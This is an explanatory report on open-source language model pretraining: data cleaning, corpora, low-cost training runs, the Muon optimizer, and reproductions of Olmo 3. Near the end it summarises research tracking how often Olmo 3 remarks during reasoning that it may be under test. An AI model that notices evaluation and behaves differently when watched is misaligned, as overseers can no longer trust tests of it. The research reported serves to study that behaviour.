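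### Removing test questions and mixing sources

Many benchmark questions are on the web, so developers try to remove them from the corpus. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages containing a question from MMLU or from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, along with at least one of the question's answer options. They deleted the matching text and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so leaked questions probably didn't explain the corpus's good results.

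Projects that reuse other people's data can train on test questions without noticing. Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model on a mixture centred on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Late in the run, the team found questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in a stored copy of data from Ai2, and had to switch to a cleaner mathematics mix.

The last step is to decide how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and used the results to predict how other mixtures would perform. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance, limiting how often any source could repeat. The resulting mixture favoured web text about science and software. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved predictions on 41 of 54 tasks and worsened them on 13. The final corpus is 76% web pages,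 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, with small amounts of mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias.

Adding respected sources doesn't always help. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, code and similar material. This raised the score of C4, an older and less carefully filtered corpus, by 2.2 points but lowered DCLM-Baseline's by 1.2.

### Free tools and ready-made corpora

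Hugging Face published DataTrove, the software it used for FineWeb, so others can repeat each step. Ai2 released datamap-rs for filtering and other processing, duplodocus for using many machines to find exact and near duplicates, and decon for removing test questions from training data. Nvidia's NeMo Curator does similar work and can run much of it on GPUs.

Many projects skip most of this work. Luo and colleagues built the Puro-2B corpus from public datasets. They mostly relied on the quality scores that came with those datasets, and deduplicated only the large web portion themselves.

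| Corpus | Size in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | about 0.34 trillion | 22 sources, including books, papers, code and web pages |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion at release | English web pages |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | Educational pages from FineWeb |
| FineWeb-2 | about 3 trillion | Web pages in over 1,000 languages |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | The best-rated English pages from the DCLM pool |
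| Dolma 3 | 9.3 trillion, of which Olmo 3 used a 5.9-trillion mix | Web pages, PDFs, code and mathematics |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion in the first version | Web pages, plus text that models rewrote or generated |
| Common Pile v0.1 | about 0.46 trillion after filtering | Openly licensed and public-domain text |

EleutherAI made The Pile when few people outside the large labs had a corpus large enough to train a serious model. Some of its successors are still growing. By December 2025, FineWeb had 25.9 billion entries and covered web crawls up to that year, according to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025). Nvidia has published versions of Nemotron-CC up to at least 2.1.

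### Copyright, blocked crawlers and languages with little text

Text that is free to download may still be under copyright. FineWeb and the original Dolma use a licence called ODC-By, which covers the collection but not the individual documents. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points out that copyright in those documents stays with their authors. Some countries have exceptions for text and data mining, but rights holders have filed many lawsuits against model developers. Copyright complaints also led to takedowns of The Pile, so a public corpus can become unavailable after people have built on it.

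A project can share a corpus without republishing the text by listing where to find it. Open Athena's *Snowball Hugging Face row replay* identifies the rows of other public datasets that Marin used to train Snowball, and users download the documents from those datasets. This works only as long as the original datasets stay online.

Publishers have also challenged Common Crawl. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the archive contained millions of paywalled news articles, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl called several of the magazine's claims false and misleading, including the accusation that it had lied to publishers. It had earlier published a list of all the legal opt-out requests it had received.

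Website owners can also block crawlers, and Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that many more began to do so in mid-2023. A block keeps pages out of future crawls but doesn't delete older copies, so open projects mainly lose access to new text. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covered 12% fewer hosts than the 45.5 million in its February crawl. The drop may be unrelated to blocking, because the number of hosts also depends on which pages Common Crawl chooses to visit.

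The main problem for most languages is too little text. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, puts FineWeb-2 at about 3 trillion tokens across more than 1,000 languages, compared with 15 trillion for English alone in the first FineWeb. The text is also hard to find, because language classifiers need reliable examples. Common Crawl and its partners have built a test for these classifiers that covers 109 languages, a small fraction of those in FineWeb-2. National projects often have to collect their own text.

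### Can openly licensed text replace the web?

The Common Pile is the best test so far. A team led by researchers at the University of Toronto, EleutherAI and other institutions (Kandpal et al.) collected its text from 30 sources whose licences let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include scientific papers, government documents, old books, code, Wikipedia and transcripts of YouTube videos. The team excluded sources whose licence labels it didn't trust, and text generated by language models, because the legal status of such text is unclear.

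The Common Pile was first tested by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test. It also beat the FineWeb model on MMLU and ARC, but did worse on most of the other tests. It was especially weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials.

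The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma v0.1-1T, on 1 trillion tokens. It scored higher on more than half of the tests than models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, including the first Llama, and did particularly well on code. Restricting training data by licence therefore need not make a model worse at that scale.

But those rival models date from 2023, and developers now train on far more text. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. The Common Pile is too small for a run of that length. Filtering cut it from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, which is only about 460 billion tokens at the 4 bytes per token implied by the team's figures. More than a third of it is US patents, most of which the team left out of the training mix because patent language is unusual. Even the 1-trillion-token run had to repeat many sources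 six times, and a 2-trillion-token version repeated some up to 16 times. Earlier research found that the benefit of repetition falls off after about four passes. To match the 5.9 trillion tokens used for the smaller Olmo 3 model, a developer would have to go through the whole corpus about 13 times.

The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile's text dates from 2020 or later. Looser filtering might also make more of it usable, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models can learn from low-quality text when good text is scarce. For now, a team can train a decent small model on openly licensed text alone, but it still needs unlicensed web text to compete with current open-weight models.

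## What can one person or a small lab train from scratch?

One person with about $100 can train a model that holds a simple conversation. A small lab can train a much more capable one. In 2026 a group at Tsinghua University used gaming graphics cards to train a model that matched a small one Alibaba had released two years earlier. The group put the computing cost at a few thousand dollars.

### Code that a learner can read

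Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanoGPT in early 2023. Its core is two Python files of about 300 lines each, one for the model and one for the training loop. A learner could read both in an evening and then reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about four days on eight A100 chips. The training run would cost about $1,000 at the hourly rate of $1.29 per GPU that Luo and colleagues assume for the older 40 GB A100. But nanoGPT has no stage that teaches a model to chat.

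Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, covers the whole process in about 8,000 lines of code, from building the tokenizer to a web page for talking to the finished model. In *nanochat*, Willison relays Karpathy's suggestion to rent eight H100s for about $24 an hour. Training for four hours costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation. According to Willison, this model has about 561 million parameters and learns from about 24 GB of FineWeb-Edu, then from some 590,000 examples of dialogue, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. nanochat can also train a version with 1.9 billion parameters on 38 billion tokens, which takes about 33 hours and costs about $800.

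These training runs are still tiny. According to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, training a GPT-2-level model takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one six-thousandth of the compute used to train the smaller Olmo 3. The guide compares the model's abilities to a kindergartner's. People train one to learn how the process works, since much better models are free to download.

The project also keeps a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2's average score on DCLM's 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* estimates that OpenAI's original run in 2019, which took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips, cost about $43,000. By the end of January 2026, nanochat could match GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code repositories, lists a March time of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same rental price.

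*OpenLanguageModel* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, July 2026) describes a library for learners who want to change the model as well as read it. The model code follows textbook diagrams, so a student can replace the attention mechanism by editing one line. The library includes 27 ready-made configurations from nine model families and picks a training method to suit the machine, from a laptop processor to several GPUs in one computer. In four matched editing tasks, users' scripts took 117 lines, compared with 171 and 195 in two similar libraries. All 20 people in an early survey found the architecture understandable, but they were a convenience sample of recent users.

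Mankash and colleagues give no training cost, but their speed test allows an estimate. A 348-million-parameter model processed about 64,400 tokens per second on four A100s. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common target for small experiments, training would take about 30 hours, or 120 GPU-hours, and cost about $215 at $1.79 per GPU-hour. The test reached an MFU of about 11%, probably because each GPU handled just 2,048 tokens per step. Larger batches might make the run considerably cheaper.

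### The speedrun

In 2024, the researcher Keller Jordan started modded-nanogpt, a contest to train a small model in the shortest time. Competitors use one machine with eight H100s to train a model on FineWeb until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. The copy of the project's history on Ecosyste.ms starts with a 45-minute run of Karpathy's llm.c code on 28 May 2024.

Even that first run would cost only about $18 at the November 2026 rental price, so almost anyone can test an idea. The Muon optimizer cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and a set of architectural changes later cut it from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. By January 2025 competitors had reduced the time to 214 seconds.

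Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the records since then and adds one of 6.7 seconds, set in October 2026. Most of the earlier ones cut the time by around 1%. These saved the most in percentage terms:

| Change | Record before and after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s → 6.7 s | 83% |
| A package including fewer layers, more 8-bit arithmetic, a table of token sequences and a new optimizer | 67.6 s → 39.9 s | 41% |
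| More 8-bit arithmetic and smaller attention vectors | 73.8 s → 67.8 s | 8% |
| An 8-bit output layer and a changed learning rate schedule | 204 s → 188.5 s | 8% |
| A table for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 104.9 s → 99.3 s | 5% |

To set the 6.7-second record, Brunborg used the machine's idle processors to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only one to five times in that text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is below 0.2. The table is a clever way to predict text, but the network itself has probably learned much less than one that reached a loss of 3.28 without hints. The earlier records are more useful to anyone who wants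 a better way to train a network.

Even those mix several kinds of progress. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Changes to the model or the way it learns saved about 19 seconds, and faster code saved about 9. AI agents now take part too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 AI models on a related optimizer contest, and the best one closed 82% of the gap to the human record.

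### Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun

AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Muon keeps a running average of the matrix's gradients. This average is also a matrix, and it can be split into independent directions, each with a strength (a singular value). Usually a few strong directions dominate, so a plain update hardly moves the model in the others, some of which may be useful. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal before it changes the parameters.

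Computing the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. It first scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1. Then it repeats an operation that changes each strength s as follows:

s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For example, two directions with strengths of 0.8 and 0.05 become about 1.12 and 0.76 after five rounds, so the ratio between them falls from 16 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The strengths don't end up exactly equal, but this doesn't seem to harm training. Developers apply Muon to the large matrices inside the layers and keep AdamW for the rest, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan* puts Muon at about 1.5 times Adam's sample efficiency, meaning it needs about a third less text to reach the same loss.

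Large developers adopted Muon quickly. In February 2025, four months after Muon's first speedrun record, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter MoE model trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot estimated that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. In July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon. Marin is using Muon for its 535-billion-parameter run.

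### Do small gains survive at large scale?

A technique that helps win a one-minute training speedrun may not help a model that trains for two months. SourcePulse notes that the speedrun code is heavily tuned to eight H100s, and some winning tricks clearly depend on the exact test. Enlarging a model can reverse a result, as it did in Mohri and colleagues' filtering experiments.

Muon's use in trillion-parameter models shows that a hobbyist-scale contest can find methods that are useful at large scale. But Moonshot found that plain Muon lost its advantage over AdamW in longer runs because parameter values grew too large, so it had to add weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, as AdamW does. For Kimi K2, it also had to stop attention scores from growing out of control. In 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford tuned each optimizer carefully and found that the speedup of Muon and similar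 optimizers over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

Some gains hold up better across model sizes. Luo and colleagues tested 8-bit arithmetic at five sizes and found that it increased loss by only 0.003 to 0.004 at each. Contest rules can also help. According to Mintlify, nanochat's leaderboard accepts only changes that should also work for models with more or fewer layers.

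Small experiments are useful for finding promising training tricks, but their estimates of the gain are unreliable. A laboratory that adopts a speedrun trick should test it at two or three larger model sizes before a long run.

### Puro-2B, trained on gaming cards

Luo and colleagues did roughly this for Puro-2B, which they released in August 2026. The model has 2 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture as Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. It trained on 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days on 24 RTX 5090 cards, then on another 960 billion in 7.2 days on 96 cards. The team measured 22,514 GPU-hours in total and puts the cost at $6,891, which gives:

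$6,891 ÷ 22,514 ≈ $0.31 per GPU-hour

Most newcomers can't get this price. Nvidia's licence terms keep RTX 5090s out of most public rental services, so the team calculated the price from its own hardware and electricity costs, spread over five years. A machine with eight cards came to about 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month. Dividing that by 8 cards, 30 days and 24 hours gives the hourly rate, which assumes the cards are never idle. The twelve machines for the second phase would cost about $1.27 million over five years, so only a group that keeps them busy with other work can get the low price.

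A team that rented H100s instead and reached an MFU of 40% would need about 11,700 GPU-hours by the rule of six. At the November 2026 price, that would cost about $34,000, which many research grants could cover.

The cards also take more work to use. Each has 32 GB of memory, which a 2-billion-parameter model would fill at 16 bytes per parameter. They also lack NVLink. The team divided the layers over two cards, later four, and avoided tensor parallelism because it requires constant traffic between cards. They modified Nvidia's driver so that cards in one machine could exchange data directly, which raised the one-way speed from 31.5 to 56 GB per second. A similar change sped up traffic between machines, but the team's report leaves out the details because of licence terms. The recipe also runs on the standard driver, but more slowly.

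Luo and colleagues estimated the saving from each main technique:

| Technique | Baseline | Gain in cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | Rented H200s | 2.7 times, from prices and data-sheet speeds |
| 8-bit numbers in most matrix multiplications | 16-bit numbers | 1.34 times |
| MuonH, a variant of Muon | Tuned Muon | 1.19 times |
| Better-rated text later in training | Random order | 1.65 times |
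| The same order, plus a constant learning rate at the end and an average of six late checkpoints | Random order | 2.40 times |

The team warns against multiplying these figures, because each has its own baseline. Some are also better supported than others. The 8-bit figure comes from a measured 1.36-times speedup, reduced slightly to account for the higher loss. The MuonH figure comes from models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Puro-2B was trained on about 700.

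MuonH keeps each matrix at its original overall size, so the learning rate directly controls the size of each adjustment relative to the matrix. In a test on a model with 170 million parameters, it reached a loss of 3.029, compared with 3.073 for ordinary Muon. But when the team adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate to give the same relative adjustments, its loss fell to 3.030. The benefit seems to come almost entirely from the schedule of relative adjustments, which other teams could copy without changing optimizer.

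The last two rows of the table depend on what the team calls the Puro Cost Scaling Law, a curve fitted to runs with text in random order:

average score = a + b × log₂(C − C₁)

C is the total cost and C₁ is the $1,840 spent on the first phase. The team's results imply that b is about 1, so each doubling of spending on the second phase adds about one point. When scores rise this slowly, a small improvement looks like a large saving. Random order scored 56.0, and the final recipe scored 57.8 at the same cost. According to the curve, random order would need about $16,550 to catch up, or 2.4 times as much. This is an extrapolation, since the team's full run cost less than half that amount.

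Some of the improvement may also come from test questions in the text the model saw last, since the team didn't check the whole corpus for them. Such contamination probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the final recipe still led by 1.2 points on average after both versions had the same broad fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues state that the $6,891 excludes preparation, failed runs and salaries. It also excludes work that other organizations had already paid for. The public datasets came with quality ratings, and the team chose between data sources partly by training copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on different samples and comparing the results.

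### How does $6,900 compare with what companies spend?

Luo and colleagues ran 15 tests on each of several small base models and estimated what it would cost to repeat their training:

| Model | Estimated cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | $6,900 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | $84,000 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | $217,000 | 60.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | $719,000 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about $1.5 million | 52.2 |

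A shorter version of Puro-2B, which cost about $4,400, also narrowly beat Qwen2-1.5B.

SmolLM3's estimated cost is 104 times Puro-2B's. SmolLM3 used about 10 times as many GPU-hours, and the Puro-2B team prices an H100 at $3.25 an hour, nearly 11 times its rate for an RTX 5090. The comparison favors Puro-2B because the H100 rate is a public rental price, while the RTX 5090 rate is the team's own cost of ownership. SmolLM3 also scored eight points higher, and the cost law suggests that closing that gap by training the same 2-billion-parameter model further would be very expensive.

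Llama 3.2 3B took 460,000 H100-hours to train and still scored lower than Puro-2B, partly because it is weak at mathematics (28% on GSM8K, against 60% for Puro-2B). But the 15 tests don't measure some of the abilities Meta paid for, such as handling about 128,000 tokens at once. Puro-2B trained on passages of 4,096 tokens.

For the Qwen models, the team had only parameter and token counts, so it assumed H100s running at an MFU of 70%. Olmo and Llama reached only about 40%, so Alibaba's real costs were probably higher than the table's figures.

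Luo and colleagues present their cost law as a guide to training the same model for less money. It does not predict the cost of training a larger model, which would be harder to train on these cards because they have little memory.

### Olmicro and research on small models

Researchers can study how models learn without paying for pretraining by using models that others have released. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight B300 chips, and the largest takes about a week on 128. Pretraining the largest therefore takes about 21,500 GPU-hours, slightly fewer than Puro-2B took, but by the rule of six it involves about five times as much arithmetic.

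Four-fifths of the layers in Ai2's Olmicro models are recurrent, which means they keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of storing data for every token. Ai2 estimates that the largest model needs 1.55 GiB of memory to keep track of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.5 GiB if every layer used attention, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). On Ai2's own tests, the largest model roughly matches SmolLM3 after training on less than half as much text. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026) notes that it is weaker than Qwen2.5 3B at mathematics and code.

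For research, the 1,707 intermediate checkpoints matter more than the scores. Ai2 saved one every 1,000 steps for most of the training and included the optimizer state, so others can resume training from any of them. A researcher with an idea about the last tenth of training can start two runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing in one of them, without repeating the earlier training. Researchers can also compare checkpoints to see when an ability appears, or test whether the model memorizes a passage after one exposure or only after several.

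EleutherAI's Pythia models made this kind of work common in 2023, but even the largest scored at chance on MMLU, so researchers couldn't use them to study how models acquire academic knowledge. Ai2 says even its smallest Olmicro model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the fifth and largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. This makes it easier to plan a larger run with the same recipe, though it doesn't show that a change to the recipe would help equally at every size.

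Small models can now also support experiments on reasoning. oaoage reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest base model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%. Outsiders can search the public training data for those problems. But PyTorchKR notes that Ai2 did not release the post-trained models or the post-training code, so anyone repeating the experiment has to build that stage themselves.

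## Can an outsider reproduce a published model from its recipe?

An outside team has repeated most of the work for one model. In September 2026, engineers at Google retrained the smaller Olmo 3 model on different chips with different software, and their base model matched Ai2's through pretraining and mid-training. They have not yet repeated the later stages.

### What a complete release contains

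Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 together with what it calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software that went into it. Three stages produce the base models:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Pool the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens on 512 H100s | 5.5 trillion tokens on 512, then 1,024 H100s | 9 trillion tokens |
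| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens on 128 H100s | Two runs of 100 billion tokens on 512 H100s each | 2 trillion tokens |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens on 256 H100s | 100 billion tokens on 1,024 H100s | 640 billion tokens |

By the rule of six, this comes to about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 1.1 × 10²⁴ for the larger. For the larger model, the team did two mid-training runs on the same data in different orders and averaged the resulting parameters.

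For each stage, Ai2 published the data mix it trained on and the larger pool. It also published a sample of about 150 billion tokens for pretraining experiments and one of 10 billion for mid-training. The post-training sets, called Dolci, cover supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The release also includes the code, settings, evaluation suite, training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

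Even this release has gaps. Ettinger and colleagues note that the published training mixes are reconstructions of the data the runs sampled. The post-training data also depends on models with closed recipes. To preference-tune the reasoning models, the team took the preferred answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. An outsider can train on the same answers but can't find out what in Alibaba's data led Qwen to produce them.

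In December 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think, made by continuing the larger reasoning model's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips. That took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which the $2.75 million estimate for Olmo 3 leaves out. These are Ai2's results from that period, in percent, for reasoning models of the same size:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32B |
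|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

Olmo was roughly level with Qwen overall, after training on about a sixth as much text, but it knew less science.

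The 32-billion-parameter base model looks weaker on tests that the team did not use during development. It averaged 61.9 on the mathematics tests that guided the team's decisions, close to the 64.7 of Qwen 2.5 32B, but scored 29.6 against Qwen's 40.7 on a mathematics test kept aside until after release. The gap in programming also grew, from about 9 points to 18. The recipe may be somewhat tuned to the tests used during development, though the reserved tests also differ in difficulty.

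### Google's retraining of Olmo 3 7B

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt, made jointly with Ai2. MaxText is Google's open training framework for TPUs, the company's own AI chips. MaxText uses JAX, a Google library, while Ai2's Olmo-core uses PyTorch, so the engineers had to rewrite the model's architecture in JAX.

The engineers began with the same random parameters Ai2 had used to start its run. Before any training, they passed the same text through both versions of the model. The most likely next token was the same in both 98.75% of the time, and they attribute the remaining difference to the change of framework.

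Ai2 publishes its training text already converted to tokens. At 4 bytes per token, the pretraining mix takes up about 24 terabytes. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* explains how to download the files and put them in a fixed random order. The pipeline also copies an Olmo-core filter that ignores the loss on any passage where a short sequence of tokens occurs 32 times or more. A run without the filter would learn from slightly different text.

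Pretraining ran on Ironwood, a recent TPU, and covered all 5.93 trillion tokens in 1.41 million steps. The loss followed Ai2's published curve and finished at the same level. Mid-training ran on an older TPU, the v5p. Amirkhanyan and colleagues report that their model also matched Ai2's on tests that used material outside the training data.

Held-out tests showed that the model in the Google run, which at one point seemed to be doing better than Ai2's, was only memorizing its training text. The cause was a bug in the data-loading code. A loader that repeats some passages too often would have this effect, because a model gets better at predicting text it has already seen. Without the held-out tests, someone comparing only the training curves could have mistaken the effect of the bug for an improvement.

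Google's engineers also departed from the original recipe in two ways. They used a single smooth learning rate schedule, whereas Ai2 had planned its schedule for 5 trillion tokens and stretched the second half during the run to reach 5.93 trillion. They also had to use the reconstructed data mix. The results still matched, so a team probably doesn't need to copy every detail of the original run.

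MFU reached 44.5% on Ironwood and 57.4% on the v5p, compared with Ai2's 43% on H100s. These figures show that the recipe can run efficiently on hardware it wasn't written for, though MFU doesn't show which chip trains the model fastest or most cheaply.

The team also lost three-quarters of its chips about three-quarters of the way through pretraining. It continued on the remaining chips with the same batch size, and each ran at nearly the same speed as before.

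This was a favourable test in some respects. Google makes both the chips and the framework, and Ai2's staff were available to help. Both organizations also had an interest in the results matching. An ordinary laboratory would have had to rent the hardware, for roughly $640,000 if it used H100s at the speed Ai2 measured.

### What counts as reproducing a model?

People use "reproduce" for at least three different results: identical numbers, a model of equal quality, and the same conclusions from experiments.

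*Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) presents a Stanford framework designed to produce exactly the same parameters whenever someone repeats a run with the same configuration, even if the run stops and resumes. This helps with debugging, because any difference between runs then points to a change in the code, data or settings.

An outsider who uses a different chip or framework usually can't reproduce a model exactly, because chips and frameworks add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the order change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training involves an enormous number of such sums.

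Google reproduced part of its own run much more closely than it reproduced Ai2's. After a machine failed during mid-training, the engineers resumed from a checkpoint and repeated 127 steps. The logged loss at every repeated step matched the earlier value to three decimal places. They did not try to match Ai2's parameters exactly.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that the reproduced 7-billion-parameter base model equals the original in quality up to the end of mid-training. But this evidence comes from one full run, and luck can affect a run. In a note on *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, the public log of a second run of an earlier Ai2 model, the team reports a series of loss spikes that the other run did not have, which it blamed on an unlucky set of random starting parameters. Google avoided that risk by starting from Ai2's parameters. Its engineers also trained a version from their own random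 start for about 50,000 steps, 3.5% of the full length, and its loss stayed close to Ai2's. That is encouraging but is only weak evidence about the rest of the run.

Two models that are equally good after mid-training may still differ in quality at the end of training. In separate experiments, Ai2 found that training loss, loss on held-out text and 16 tests with short passages did not predict how well a model would handle texts of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens after training on long documents. Google has written recipes for the long-document and post-training stages but had not run them when it published its results.

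Researchers often care most about whether an experiment leads to the same conclusion on another run or model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that early in training, EleutherAI's Pythia models behave almost as if attention averaged over the text instead of picking out particular tokens. It then found the same in OLMo 2, which has a different architecture and corpus. The deviation from this behaviour was 0.0713 in OLMo 2 and 0.0720 in Pythia. The comparison leaves out the very start of training because the earliest OLMo 2 checkpoint comes after 630 million tokens.

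### A rerun that changed 0.135% of the data

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at KTH in Stockholm repeated an official training stage with one deliberate change. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they asked whether someone can tell from a finished model that it was trained on a particular document. This question matters in copyright disputes but is hard to test on models with closed training data.

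The group started from the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from just before mid-training and reconstructed the exact order of the next 50 billion tokens Ai2 had trained it on. They collected 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The insertions replaced 0.135% of the tokens. Ai2's own model, trained on the same text apart from the insertions, served as the control, so the group had to train only one model.

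Training on a new document once raised the probability the model gave to each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with a matched document left out of training. That difference is too small to identify most single documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the main test caught only 3.8% of those inserted. But a test that combined 13 matched pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive without being able to prove it for any one article.

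The control was necessary because scientific papers that the group had not inserted also became about 4% more likely per token. The model had seen more papers of the same kind and had become better at predicting them in general. Without the matched partners, this effect would have looked like evidence that the model had trained on those papers.

Banaei and colleagues also measured how exact the control has to be. When they replaced it with another Ai2 run that used the same data in a different order, the number of pairs needed rose only from 13 to 14. When they used the checkpoint from before mid-training, it rose to 87. In this experiment, repeating the recipe was almost as good as repeating the exact run, and much better than having only an earlier copy of the model.

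### Is a recipe open if few people can afford to run it?

A recipe that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run is arguably not open in practice. Ai2 partly concedes this. Wiggers writes that many academic researchers and smaller laboratories cannot afford the computation needed to develop advanced models.

But most people who use these releases don't repeat the whole run. OLMo 2 1B has about 1.5 billion parameters, so by the rule of six, the 50 billion tokens of the KTH rerun would take about 310 H100-hours at an MFU of 40%. That would cost around $900 at the November 2026 price, excluding post-training and evaluation. By starting from Ai2's checkpoint, the group avoided repeating the earlier 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, which would cost about $73,000.

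Some research needs no pretraining. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the Olmo 3 training corpus for reworded test questions, which ordinary filters miss. Its abstract reports near-copies of 76% of the questions in a CodeForces programming test and of every question in MBPP, another programming test. Fine-tuning on near-copies raised scores by up to 22 percentage points, including on questions from the same test that had no copy in the fine-tuning data, but usually didn't help on related tests. This casts some doubt on Olmo's programming scores, and Qwen's may have the same problem.

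Other researchers compare checkpoints from successive training stages. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* tracks how often the model remarks, while reasoning, that it may be taking a test. Such remarks were rare in the base model and common after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning sharply reduced them, and reinforcement learning brought them back on every benchmark. A reader of the paper disputed its explanation for the drop. The preferred answers contained more of these remarks than the rejected ones, so in a simple model of preference tuning, the remarks should have become more common. Because the checkpoints and preference data are public, others can test competing explanations.

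Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used the post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual preference examples, and tested fixes that kept the wider benefits of the training. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a similar search through pretraining data, which found that dialogue-heavy writing had an outsized influence on social reasoning. Ai2 published both accounts to promote its models, so they are better evidence that people use the releases than that the methods work well.

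People also run the recipe at smaller sizes. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture and saved copies at different points in pretraining. They gave each copy the same later training, including reinforcement learning, to see how the amount of pretraining affects reasoning. ArchSpace-Collection's *OLMo3-1B-stage2* is a 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a size Ai2 never released. Its developers trained it, apparently on 512 neural processors, as a baseline for testing two changes to the architecture.

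The objection still holds for questions about pretraining at full size. A university group that wants to know how a different web filter would affect a 7-billion-parameter model can't learn that from Ai2's checkpoints, because Ai2 trained them all on filtered text that it chose. The group would have to pay for a new run or rely on small models and hope the result carries over.

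## How large a model has an open project trained?

On 5 November 2026, Open Athena's ten-person Marin team finished pretraining Marin 535B-A23B on 18 trillion tokens. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. By total parameters, it is probably the largest model that an open project has trained.

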